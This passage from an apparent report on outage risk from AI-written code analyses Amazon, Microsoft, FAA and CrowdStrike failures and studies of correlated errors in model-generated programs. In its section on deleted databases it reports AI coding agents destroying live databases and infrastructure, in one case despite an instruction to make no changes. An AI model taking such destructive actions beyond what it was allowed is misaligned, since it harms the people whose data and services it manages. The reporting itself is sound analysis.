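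The friction was temporary. At the same event, an AWS speaker said that dozens of its teams now release code at least ten times faster than they did in 2025. At ten times the pace, a review step that took a tenth of a team's time in 2025 would take all of it if it still applied to every change.

### Code, actions and advice

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as AI involvement. An AI model may write code that keeps running after the model has finished, an AI agent may take an action such as deleting a server, or a person may act on an AI's advice. "Gen-AI assisted changes" could cover all three, while "AI-written code" covers only the first, so the briefing note and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. The distinction matters for the claim about civilizational catastrophe, although the newsletter Last Week in AWS made fun of Amazon's careful wording.

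The claim depends on code that stays in place, because only such code can carry a latent defect in thousands of installations for years. An agent's harmful action usually takes effect at once, so engineers notice it quickly and can look up what the agent did. When an engineer makes a change on an AI's advice, the engineer knows what changed and can try to reverse it. Neither the Kiro deletion nor the wiki mistake left behind a program that nobody understood, so neither is the kind of AI-generated software failure that the six conditions describe. The line between code and action is blurred in practice, since cloud engineers often create and delete servers by running short scripts, and an agent may write such a script to act.

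The wiki incident is relevant to condition 2 because an engineer relied on a tool's account of a system, and the tool relied on an outdated page. A person who read the page directly might have made the same mistake, but would have had a chance to notice its age. Hanna and Muldowney worry about this kind of weakness because they fear that layoffs remove the people who know how old systems work. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, though no evidence ties those cuts to this mistake.

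In the reporting on these outages, the closest match to the claim is a near miss at another company. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software. An AI assistant had written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's own systems. Loker thinks it might have passed a quick review and would then have crashed the database. An Amazon engineer told Nolan anonymously that some people at Amazon have stopped reviewing code, which, if common, would let more such code through.

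### Deleted databases

AI agents have also deleted data at smaller organizations. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which sells AI coding tools, deleted the live database of a project the software investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to make no changes. He recovered the data. In April 2026 an agent deleted a startup's database.

Nolan describes a similar case in more detail. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the network, the services and a database holding years of course records. Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent handle the changes from start to finish.

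No attacker controlled any of these agents, and each incident damaged only one organization. Grigorev and Lemkin knew almost immediately what had gone wrong, and a usable copy of the data existed. An agent with enough permissions to erase the copies as well could make the loss permanent, so separate backups that no agent can reach matter a good deal for condition 5. Even if the loss were permanent, many organizations would have to lose their data together for the harm to approach condition 6.

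### What surveys can support

Surveys can cover more than a few famous cases, but much of the available data comes from companies with something to sell. The cloud company Fastly surveyed developers in July 2025, and nearly 30 percent of the senior ones said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior ones. This is useful evidence of how developers see their own work, but it does not measure how often AI code takes a service down.

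Surveys that ask companies directly whether AI code has caused an outage also depend on the respondent knowing the cause. In March 2026, an Amazon manager who had read the first draft of the briefing note could honestly have answered yes, while a spokesperson could have answered no. "At least one outage" may mean that a reporting page was down for ten minutes or that a shop was down for six hours. A high share of yes answers would show that many firms believe AI code has caused them an outage at some point. To show that AI makes outages more frequent, a survey would also have to ask about outages from human-written code and how many changes of each kind the firm had made.

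### Why outsiders can seldom tell

Companies keep their code and most of their internal reviews private, so outsiders usually learn about a cause from a short official statement or a leak. Second-hand accounts then present uncertain claims as fact. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code, a cause Amazon denies. An AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views, but a researcher counting entries would still record this one as a confirmed case. People may also suspect AI in outages with no known link to it. After a Microsoft outage in November 2026, Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* asked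 whether AI-written code was responsible, although Microsoft had not attributed the outage to such code.

Even full access to the code would not settle how far AI was to blame, because most outages have several causes. Tighter permissions, a second reviewer or a more cautious agent might each have prevented the deletion at AWS in December. The wider argument depends on whether AI raises the rate of failure.

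The share of outages that involve AI doesn't show whether AI makes outages more likely. If a hypothetical company made 1,000 changes a month, 800 of them with AI, and eight of its ten outages followed AI-assisted changes, AI would be involved in 80 percent of the outages. But one change in 100 would have led to an outage with or without AI. Even this comparison would be uncertain, because only two outages followed human changes and developers may give AI the easier work. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but outsiders don't have the company's records to check this.

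The comparison also becomes harder as AI writes more of the code. In November 2026 Amazon released AWS Emulator, a program that imitates its cloud on a developer's own computer. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of AI agents wrote every line of it. Because this is public, it won't take a leaked document to establish whether AI wrote the code behind a bug, but the program has no human-written part whose failure rate could serve as a comparison.

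## The Microsoft and air traffic control outages of November 2026

Unlike the Amazon failures that insiders linked to AI tools, two failures in November 2026 spread widely. A fault in the servers behind Microsoft's email service spread around the world in under two hours. A day later, trouble with a router in Arkansas led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, to halt departures across the country. Neither outage has a confirmed link to AI, but both are relevant to condition 4, which concerns how failures spread, because Microsoft and the FAA have explained the spread in unusual detail.

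### A fix that waited three months

Microsoft 365 is a package of online services that includes Outlook email, file storage, and the chat and meeting program Teams. About 430 million people use it. When someone opens their mailbox, their device first connects to one of a large group of servers called the networking gateway, which passes the connection to Exchange Online, the service that holds the mail. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) compares these servers to a front door.

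In July 2026 Microsoft released a Windows fix, made only for the gateway servers, with a latent defect that could cause lock contention. A lock makes parts of a program take turns using shared data, and contention is the queue that forms. Newer servers have more processor cores, so more parts run at once and the queue can grow faster. In a bad case the queue takes up all the server's processor time and memory, and the server stops responding.

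Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks, which normally lets engineers stop a release if something breaks, but nothing broke for more than three months. Microsoft had also run load tests, which send artificial traffic to a server to see how it performs. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), said those tests used different traffic and concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. The defect was least likely to appear on those machines.

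Three ordinary events then coincided on 12 November. At 01:07 UTC an automated system moved Teams traffic from a second gateway onto the main one, which Exchange Online uses. Such moves are routine, because Microsoft keeps two gateways of different design so that one can take over from the other. Nearly 14 percent of the main gateway's server capacity was also out of service. Microsoft first blamed an unrelated problem from the day before, but its final account, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance. Finally, North American offices reached their busiest hours. At 16:20 UTC, or 11:20 a.m. in New York, users began to lose access to their mailboxes. Microsoft maintains that its servers could normally have handled all three events together.

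When a gateway server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends its connections to working servers. Those servers had the same fix, and the extra load made them lock up too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), although El Cronista (2026) applies that figure only to North America. Microsoft divides the gateway into partitions to keep a failure in one from reaching the others, but a separate fault stopped them from containing this failure, and it spread from region to region.

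The servers backed each other up, but this did not protect against a common-mode failure. The second gateway was a better backup because its design was different. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to it and recovered earlier. Exchange Online could not, "for scale reasons", so email had no alternative route.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a hypothetical example, a gateway has 100 servers, each able to carry one unit of traffic, and total traffic is 70 units, so each server carries 0.7. Then 14 servers go offline and 12 units of extra traffic arrive. The remaining 86 servers now carry 82 units, or about 0.953 each. A server without the defect could handle this load, but the defect locks any server whose load rises above 0.95.

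| Case | Traffic | Working servers | Load per server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors | 82 | 86 | 0.953 | Servers lock up |
| No servers offline | 82 | 100 | 0.820 | Service continues |
| No extra traffic | 70 | 86 | 0.814 | Service continues |
| No defect | 82 | 86 | 0.953 | Service continues |

Removing any one factor prevents the cascade. With all three present, when the first server locks up, the remaining 85 share the 82 units, or 0.965 each, so the next one is even more likely to fail. After four failures, 82 servers carry 82 units and each is full. One more failure would overload healthy servers too, and the collapse would then continue even without the defect that started it.

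The longer engineers waited, the more traffic they would have had to turn away to stop the cascade. At the start, they could have prevented it by turning away a little over 0.3 units of traffic, less than half a percent. After ten failures they would have had to turn away 12 percent, and with only 20 of the 100 servers left, 77 percent. Engineers call this load shedding. It works best when a machine does it immediately, because a person is unlikely to notice such a small overload in time.

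Working partitions would also limit the damage. If the 100 servers formed five equal groups that never passed traffic to one another, the collapse of one group would cut off only a fifth of the users.

The example makes the failure look more predictable than it was. Real servers don't have one sharp limit, and Lamanna said moving Teams changed the pattern of traffic as well as the amount. According to an internal memo, he also said the component had been through roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures, a record that gives engineers little reason to expect a total collapse.

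### Why the repair took a day

Engineers did not know at first what had gone wrong. They checked whether attackers were flooding the system with traffic, and at one point 1,000 employees were on the same call, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Microsoft objasnil příčinu globálního výpadku služeb*. Microsoft took until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a surge in traffic. A Microsoft vice president described more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, according to a Reuters report on internal memos cited in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*. Diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems, and senior engineers struggled to form a clear picture.

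Those chats ran on Teams, one of the services the outage had disrupted, and they worked because Teams could switch to the other gateway. If Teams had depended on the failed gateway as completely as email did, the engineers would have lost a main means of coordinating the repair.

The quickest way to fix a bad change is usually to undo it, and Microsoft has tools for this, such as switches that turn off a new feature. But *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Lamanna as saying that the company could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier. Engineers had to write an update to restore the old behaviour, and they began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November.

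Engineers then took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. Servers that returned too early locked again under the connections that had built up. In the invented example, 20 servers returning alone would face 82 units of traffic, about four times what they could carry, before counting any backlog. Engineers therefore worked on servers in large groups, sometimes more than half a region at once. Microsoft puts the end of the outage at 16:10 UTC, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began.

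Finding the defect and preparing the update took about 15 of those hours, and installing it took about nine. Engineers who had never understood the code would probably have taken longer to find the defect. An AI model that found it in minutes could have saved most of the 15 hours, but the restarts would still have taken most of a working day. AI help therefore weakens condition 5 less than it might seem to, at least for failures that disable thousands of machines.

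Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since promised smaller failure zones, separate pools of gateway capacity and a new way of distributing traffic. Microsoft is also working on load shedding, and it wants AI agents to help engineers read system data during a failure. But its goal of taking urgent security fixes from detection to safe worldwide release within an hour could make such failures more likely. An earlier fix took five or six days. The July defect would have escaped notice at either speed, but if a defect takes a day to appear, a one-hour release would already have put it on every server, when a slower release would have caught it on a few.

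### Hospitals, courts and police

In Britain the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors' practices and community services. Some hospitals cancelled operations and some staff used paper records, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The outage also delayed urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer, and any resulting harm would take months to appear. A Toronto hospital network declared a "code grey", its signal for an infrastructure failure.

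Courts in Singapore and the Supreme Court of the Philippines had problems, and law enforcement agencies had trouble processing bail payments. International Business Times' *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that some British police forces lost email and online crime reporting, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council told people with urgent concerns to telephone. The telephone worked as a manual fallback because it did not run through Microsoft's gateway.

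Undelivered email can wait in a queue during an outage. Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver messages for 24 hours, which was barely longer than the outage, and clearing the backlog took until the next day. Microsoft extended the limit to 48 hours during the repair and found no permanently lost business messages. A service that can extend its deadline has much more time for repairs than a hospital running on a fixed supply of fuel.

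Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Early estimates are rough, and much of the delayed work probably got done later. Even a $10 billion loss would be too small to count by the standard on the Future of Humanity Institute's page, and it would take more than 1,400 such outages to reach $10 trillion. To meet condition 6, a failure would have to last much longer or stop services that people cannot postpone using.

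### The ground stop

The air traffic failure began at about 3:30 p.m. in New York on 13 November, a little over four hours after Microsoft's outage ended. The US government found no sign that the two were linked. The FAA's telecommunications network carries radio calls and radar data between remote sites and control centres. The contractor L3Harris was replacing the network's copper lines with optical fibre. The work included new routers, which pass data between parts of a network.

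FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the cause to a House subcommittee on 1 December, in testimony quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. On 21 October, a technician tried to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and gave up. He tried again on 13 November without knowing that the main fibre line had a fault. The fault prevented the router from configuring itself properly, but the technician "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words. The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread through the network.

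The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Modern equipment would easily handle that rate, only 200 to 250 a second, but it made the older equipment unstable. The FAA also suspected a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, at times on both the primary and backup lines. The backup lines gave little protection because they led into the same overloaded network as the primary lines.

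The parties still disagree about the cause. L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, that the change from copper to fibre made the problem worse, and that it had asked the manufacturer for a software change (Hanson 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the router was sound and the contractor had made the error. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no request to change its software, according to Travel Noire (2026). All three have an interest in the answer. Bedford also conceded that the incident had exposed a flaw in the network's design. That flaw explains more about the outage than the dispute does, because one bad installation should not be able to disturb 17 control centres, whoever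 is to blame.

L3Harris ended the flood by blocking traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The repair took under five hours because the trouble came from two places that engineers could cut off. Microsoft's engineers could not do the same because the defect was on every server.

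### Stopping safely

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and all of them could still land. The failure was partial, and controllers used the remaining radio frequencies and radar feeds. Critical military, police and emergency flights continued.

The FAA stopped departures, following the same logic as load shedding. An aircraft at a gate is in a safe state because it needs nothing from a controller and can wait without anything getting worse. An aircraft in flight is not, but it can reach a safe state by landing. Once departures stop, each landing leaves controllers with fewer aircraft to watch, so their workload shrinks along with their ability to handle it. Microsoft's gateway instead gave the same work to fewer and fewer machines.

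This safety comes from design choices. Aircraft carry reserve fuel, pilots train for the loss of radio contact, and officials have the authority to halt flights before they know what is wrong. Officials also accept major disruption for the sake of safety. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, though not all because of the stop, and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

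Some systems, such as ventilators and a city's water pumps, can't be stopped without causing harm. Air travel can stop for an evening because other services keep running, but a country whose cargo flights stayed grounded for weeks would start to run short of medicines and spare parts. A safe stop also requires people to notice that their data is unreliable. Controllers saw signals come and go, but they would have had much less reason to stop anything if the software had displayed old aircraft positions as current. Parris's scanner found more error-hiding patterns of this general kind in AI-written files than in human-written ones, so AI-generated software could make it harder to recognize when to stop.

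### The argument over AI

The two outages came in the same week as failures at United Airlines, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several banks, and many people blamed AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, did so on the evening of the ground stop in *What could possibly go wrong?* (Marcus, 2026), noting that the FAA had just announced a nationwide rollout of an AI tool for routing flights. Bedford's later explanation did not attribute any part of the failure to that tool. Three days after the ground stop, in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus wrote that AI appeared to be partly responsible for the wider series of problems. His examples included a cyberattack, which falls outside the claim because it involves intent to harm, and he acknowledged that one item on his original list, a problem at the railway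 company Amtrak, was unrelated.

Other critics blame how companies have treated their staff. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, says executives have replaced veteran developers with code from language models. Hanna and Muldowney blame lost knowledge and neglected upkeep more than faulty AI code. They want Congress, which can compel the FAA to answer, to press the agency on whether such code played a part.

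Their account fits the ground stop better than Microsoft's outage. The FAA was running an ageing network, was late in replacing it and had overlooked a weakness in its design, which suggests neglected upkeep. Duffy also admitted that the agency should have supervised its contractor better. At Microsoft the faulty code was only months old, and engineers who could read it found and corrected the defect overnight. The scattered diagnostic data suggests that no one had a full view of the system, but Microsoft has published nothing that connects this to layoffs.

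A third explanation is that AI contributed indirectly. AI tools now find security flaws so fast that organizations rush to apply fixes, and some fixes break things. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in a single month, up from about 170 a year earlier. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner and the former White House official Anne Neuberger both favour this explanation, and that Neuberger suspected it was behind the NSA's outage. It is plausible for some of the failures, but it does not fit the ground stop, which involved a contractor replacing an old copper line. Microsoft has not said what the July fix was for, and the release was spread over several weeks, so it was hardly rushed.

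Microsoft first attributed the outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the company later denied the outage came from "AI / agents". Even if no agent caused the outage, it could have begun with a fix that a model helped write. According to El Cronista's summary of the final report, Microsoft also ruled out the use of AI tools. Outsiders cannot check this, and Microsoft sells such tools, but nothing it has published about the defect suggests that AI was involved.

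In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026), the programmer Chris Woodruff accepts the denials but finds them more worrying than an admission would be, because these systems failed even though people had designed, reviewed and tested them in the traditional way, and companies are now weakening that process. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on what the traditional process contributed. Reviewing the July fix more carefully might not have helped, because lock contention is hard to spot by reading code and depends on the machine. The missing safeguard was a load test on the newest servers with realistic traffic. Companies can run such tests on code from any source, and AI could make them cheaper.

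The volume of code is a stronger reason for concern. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one change in 10,000 carries a defect like the one from July. A company that makes 10,000 changes a year has about a 63 percent chance of introducing at least one. If AI lets it make 30,000 changes of the same quality, the chance rises to 95 percent, and the expected number of such defects rises from one a year to three.

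Load shedding, partitions and a backup of different design would limit a cascade whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty code. But most of these protections are software too, and the partitions failed during the Microsoft outage. If a company has the same model write both a service and its safeguards, a mistake the model tends to make could end up in both.

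## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and its effect on hospitals

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because each had received the same faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike. The crashes did not spread from one computer to another, as failures did in the Microsoft outage of November 2026, when each server that failed pushed its work onto the others. The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest large example of a common-mode failure, which is part of condition 3.

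CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company releases new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sends small files of detection rules so that Falcon can recognize new methods of attack. In July 2024 those files went to all customers at once.

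### A rule with 21 fields

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule whose definition had 21 fields, while the program supplied only 20 values. Detection rules compare patterns with values that describe what the computer is doing. A new version of Falcon added this type in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate.

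At first this did no harm. In the company's tests and in the first rules it released, the 21st field held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule with a specific pattern in that field. Falcon looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list and crashed. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error stopped the whole computer.

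CrowdStrike's validator checked each rule before release, but it passed the faulty one because it relied on a definition that listed 21 input fields, when the sensor supplied only 20. The tool that engineers used to write rules relied on the same definition, so it did not catch the error either.

The miscount had been in customers' computers for nearly five months. CrowdStrike had released the version of Falcon containing it in stages, but the defect went unnoticed because it had no effect until a later rule triggered it. Releasing the rule in stages would have exposed the defect, since affected computers crashed almost at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to 1 percent of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

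Nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests that an AI model wrote the faulty code. The company has since made its build tools count the fields, made Falcon check the length of the list before reading it, and begun releasing rules in stages. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* quotes a company executive as saying that CrowdStrike now treats these updates "as code". Before the outage, it classed them as configuration data. An organization that carefully reviews AI-written programs could leave a similar gap if it lets a model write settings and rules that nobody reviews.

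### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so computers that came online later were safe. But Falcon loads early in the startup process, and many of the affected machines crashed again before they could download the correction. A technician had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file. Machines with encrypted disks also needed a 48-digit key, and some organizations had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too.

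If a hospital had 5,000 crashed computers and 25 technicians, and each repair took 15 minutes, each technician would have 50 hours of work. They could repair the 500 most important machines in the first five hours. According to CrowdStrike, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

Engineers knew within hours which file to delete. The delay came from the number of machines and the need to reach each one, not from the lack of understanding that condition 2 describes. As with the restarts at Microsoft, a faster diagnosis would not have shortened that part of the repair.

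Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. It attributes the wide effects to CrowdStrike's use by large organizations that run critical services. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a hearing record, lists grounded flights, cancelled surgeries, disrupted emergency call systems and closed shops. It also cites an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses, which is far too little to meet condition 6.

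### What American hospitals lost

No public body tracks whether hospital computer systems are working. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage from outside the hospitals, using a system the researchers were already building to detect ransomware attacks. The study covered US hospitals that use Epic, a widely used program for patient records. Every three hours, the researchers checked which of each hospital's internet addresses responded, and counted a disruption when the number responding fell well below that hospital's normal level. Every two and a half hours, they also tested the connections through which other software requests patient records.

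Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759, or 34 percent, showed a disruption just after the update. The researchers judged that 239 of the 1,098 services that went offline directly concerned patients. These included access to records and scans, fetal monitoring and the transfer of documents between hospitals. Another 169 supported the hospital's work, such as staff schedules and networked printers, and 58 supported research. The remaining services, more than half, were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

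About 58 percent of the disruptions ended within six hours, and about 8 percent lasted more than 48. The record connections had a median downtime of 5.1 hours. Recovery may have been slower for staff on the wards than these figures suggest, because the scans could detect only systems connected to the public internet, and a hospital would probably repair its central servers before the computers at patients' bedsides.

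The count of 759 could be too low or too high. The scans could miss outages at hospitals whose systems sit behind a firewall or in a cloud company's data centre, and the number of responding addresses sometimes drops for ordinary reasons. The paper gives ordinary-day figures only for the record connections, which averaged six failures a day in the two weeks before the outage and had 128 on the day itself. That is strong evidence of a real disruption, but it doesn't show how many of the other hospitals would have been counted on an ordinary day.

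The study has no data on patients, so it cannot show whether anyone died because of the outage. Tully and colleagues cite evidence that medical errors become more likely when staff lose their systems without warning, but say that data on patient outcomes are lacking. Researchers estimated deaths from the 2003 North American blackout by comparing death records from the blackout with those from ordinary days. A similar study could look for deaths from the CrowdStrike outage, but a small increase spread over hundreds of hospitals for a few hours would be hard to detect.

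### Working without the systems

When their computers fail, hospitals switch to manual "downtime procedures". Staff write notes and orders on paper, deliver laboratory results by phone or in person, and type everything in when the system returns. Hospitals also reduce the work they must do by hand. Some large academic hospitals that could not open patient records on 19 July cancelled planned operations, which left more staff for patients who could not wait. Some of the largest US laboratory companies also had delays, so even a hospital whose computers worked could have waited for test results.

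Cyberattacks show more clearly how long hospitals can continue like this. They are deliberate, so they fall outside the claim, but they require the same fallback. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a health-care commentary on the CrowdStrike incident, reports an average downtime of more than 24 days after a successful attack and an average cost of $10 million. Hospitals can therefore work without their main systems for weeks, at some risk to patients. Paper does not run out as generator fuel does, so the limits are more likely to be staff fatigue and the capacity of neighbouring hospitals.

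When one hospital's systems fail, a neighbouring hospital that is still working can take its ambulances and patients, though it may struggle. Tully and colleagues cite earlier research that linked a ransomware attack to disruption in nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. But a common-mode failure can disable both hospitals on the same morning.

### Why backups fail together

Suppose a hospital's records server fails on one day in 100, and the hospital adds identical backup servers. In the first case below, the servers fail independently. In the second, one failure in ten comes from a fault that stops all the servers on the same day.

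| Number of servers | Chance that all fail on a given day, independent faults | Chance that all fail, one failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The shared fault stops every server on one day in 1,000, however many servers there are. In this example, adding a second server removes about nine tenths of the risk, and adding a third removes almost nothing.

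Common-mode failures between hospitals are harder to see in advance. Suppose a region has 100 hospitals, each of which loses its records on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one hospital is down on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more are down together is less than one in a million. If all the failures come from shared faults, all 100 hospitals go down together on one day in 100, and none go down on the other days. Each hospital has the same reliability record in both cases, so a manager who looks only at that record can't tell whether the failures are independent or shared.

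### Knight and Leveson's experiment

One remedy is to have separate teams write the same program and use the answer most versions give, which corrects a mistake in any single version. This is called N-version programming, and it works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

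Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives slightly different answers when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and they did not blame the specification.

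The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that Knight and Leveson had claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how teams work would do little to reduce shared failures. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* added that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can establish that separate versions fail independently.

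### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 made no mistakes in a million further tests, a much better record than the students'. However, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

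Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0), which lie nearly in a line, the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, and the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake can report that the points don't fit when they do.

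The programs' failures overlapped very closely. The paper's comparison of pairs implies that 16 of the 48 programs failed on exactly the same inputs, although they came from different models and used different languages. About a quarter of possible groups of three contain at least two of those 16, so their shared wrong answer wins the vote. Voting still cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131. The specification has been public for decades, so solutions to it may have appeared in some models' training data, which could explain some of the overlap.

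Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Programs that passed a few basic tests had an average reliability of 0.88, and a vote among five programs raised this to 0.91. That was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, or 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, which can easily trigger latent defects if they haven't been tested.

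It is less clear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had failures that overlapped less with those of other models, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the opposite with more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. People would also choose some of the same tempting wrong answers, so part of that excess is not specific to AI. The Nogueira study is closer to the present question because it tested code, but it used mostly small or older models.

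Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging other models' answers overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. If the same is true of code, the AI reviewers that now check most changes at some companies would be most likely to miss mistakes they would have made themselves.

Studies of security weaknesses show similar patterns. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested several AI tools on the same kinds of small automation program, such as an email sender and a folder monitor, and reports that only three of the weaknesses it found were unique to one tool. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) identifies training data as the most plausible source of such overlap, since the models learned from the same kinds of insecure public code. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities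 from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) finds that each model also has its own weaknesses, which recur in unrelated applications. If both findings hold, two companies are likely to share some faults whichever models they use, and more if they use the same one.

### Different models, tests and staged releases

The counterargument is that companies use different models, write their own tests and release changes in stages, rather than all asking one model for the same program. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) supports part of this. It examined 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that the types of error varied strongly with the model and the programming language, though even the largest models often made simple mistakes. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed any test.

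AI could make software more varied. Every copy of Falcon had the same miscount because one supplier served thousands of organizations. If each hospital had a model write its own security program, the programs would share some coding patterns, but they would be unlikely to crash within the same 78 minutes. The risk of shared faults rises if AI-written code replaces programs that separate teams wrote, and may fall if it replaces one program that everybody buys. With separate programs, though, each hospital would have to find and repair its own faults, perhaps without anyone who understood the code.

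Staged release is a strong protection when a fault appears quickly, and companies can use it whoever wrote the code. But they may know about it and still not use it. At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell described a faulty 2007 update from the security company Symantec that also crashed Windows computers. Symantec then began to release updates in increments and built a way to restore computers automatically to a working state. CrowdStrike began releasing its rules in stages only after its own outage, 17 years later. Security companies have a reason to hurry, since a rule that arrives late leaves customers open to attack.

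### AI-written code in medicine

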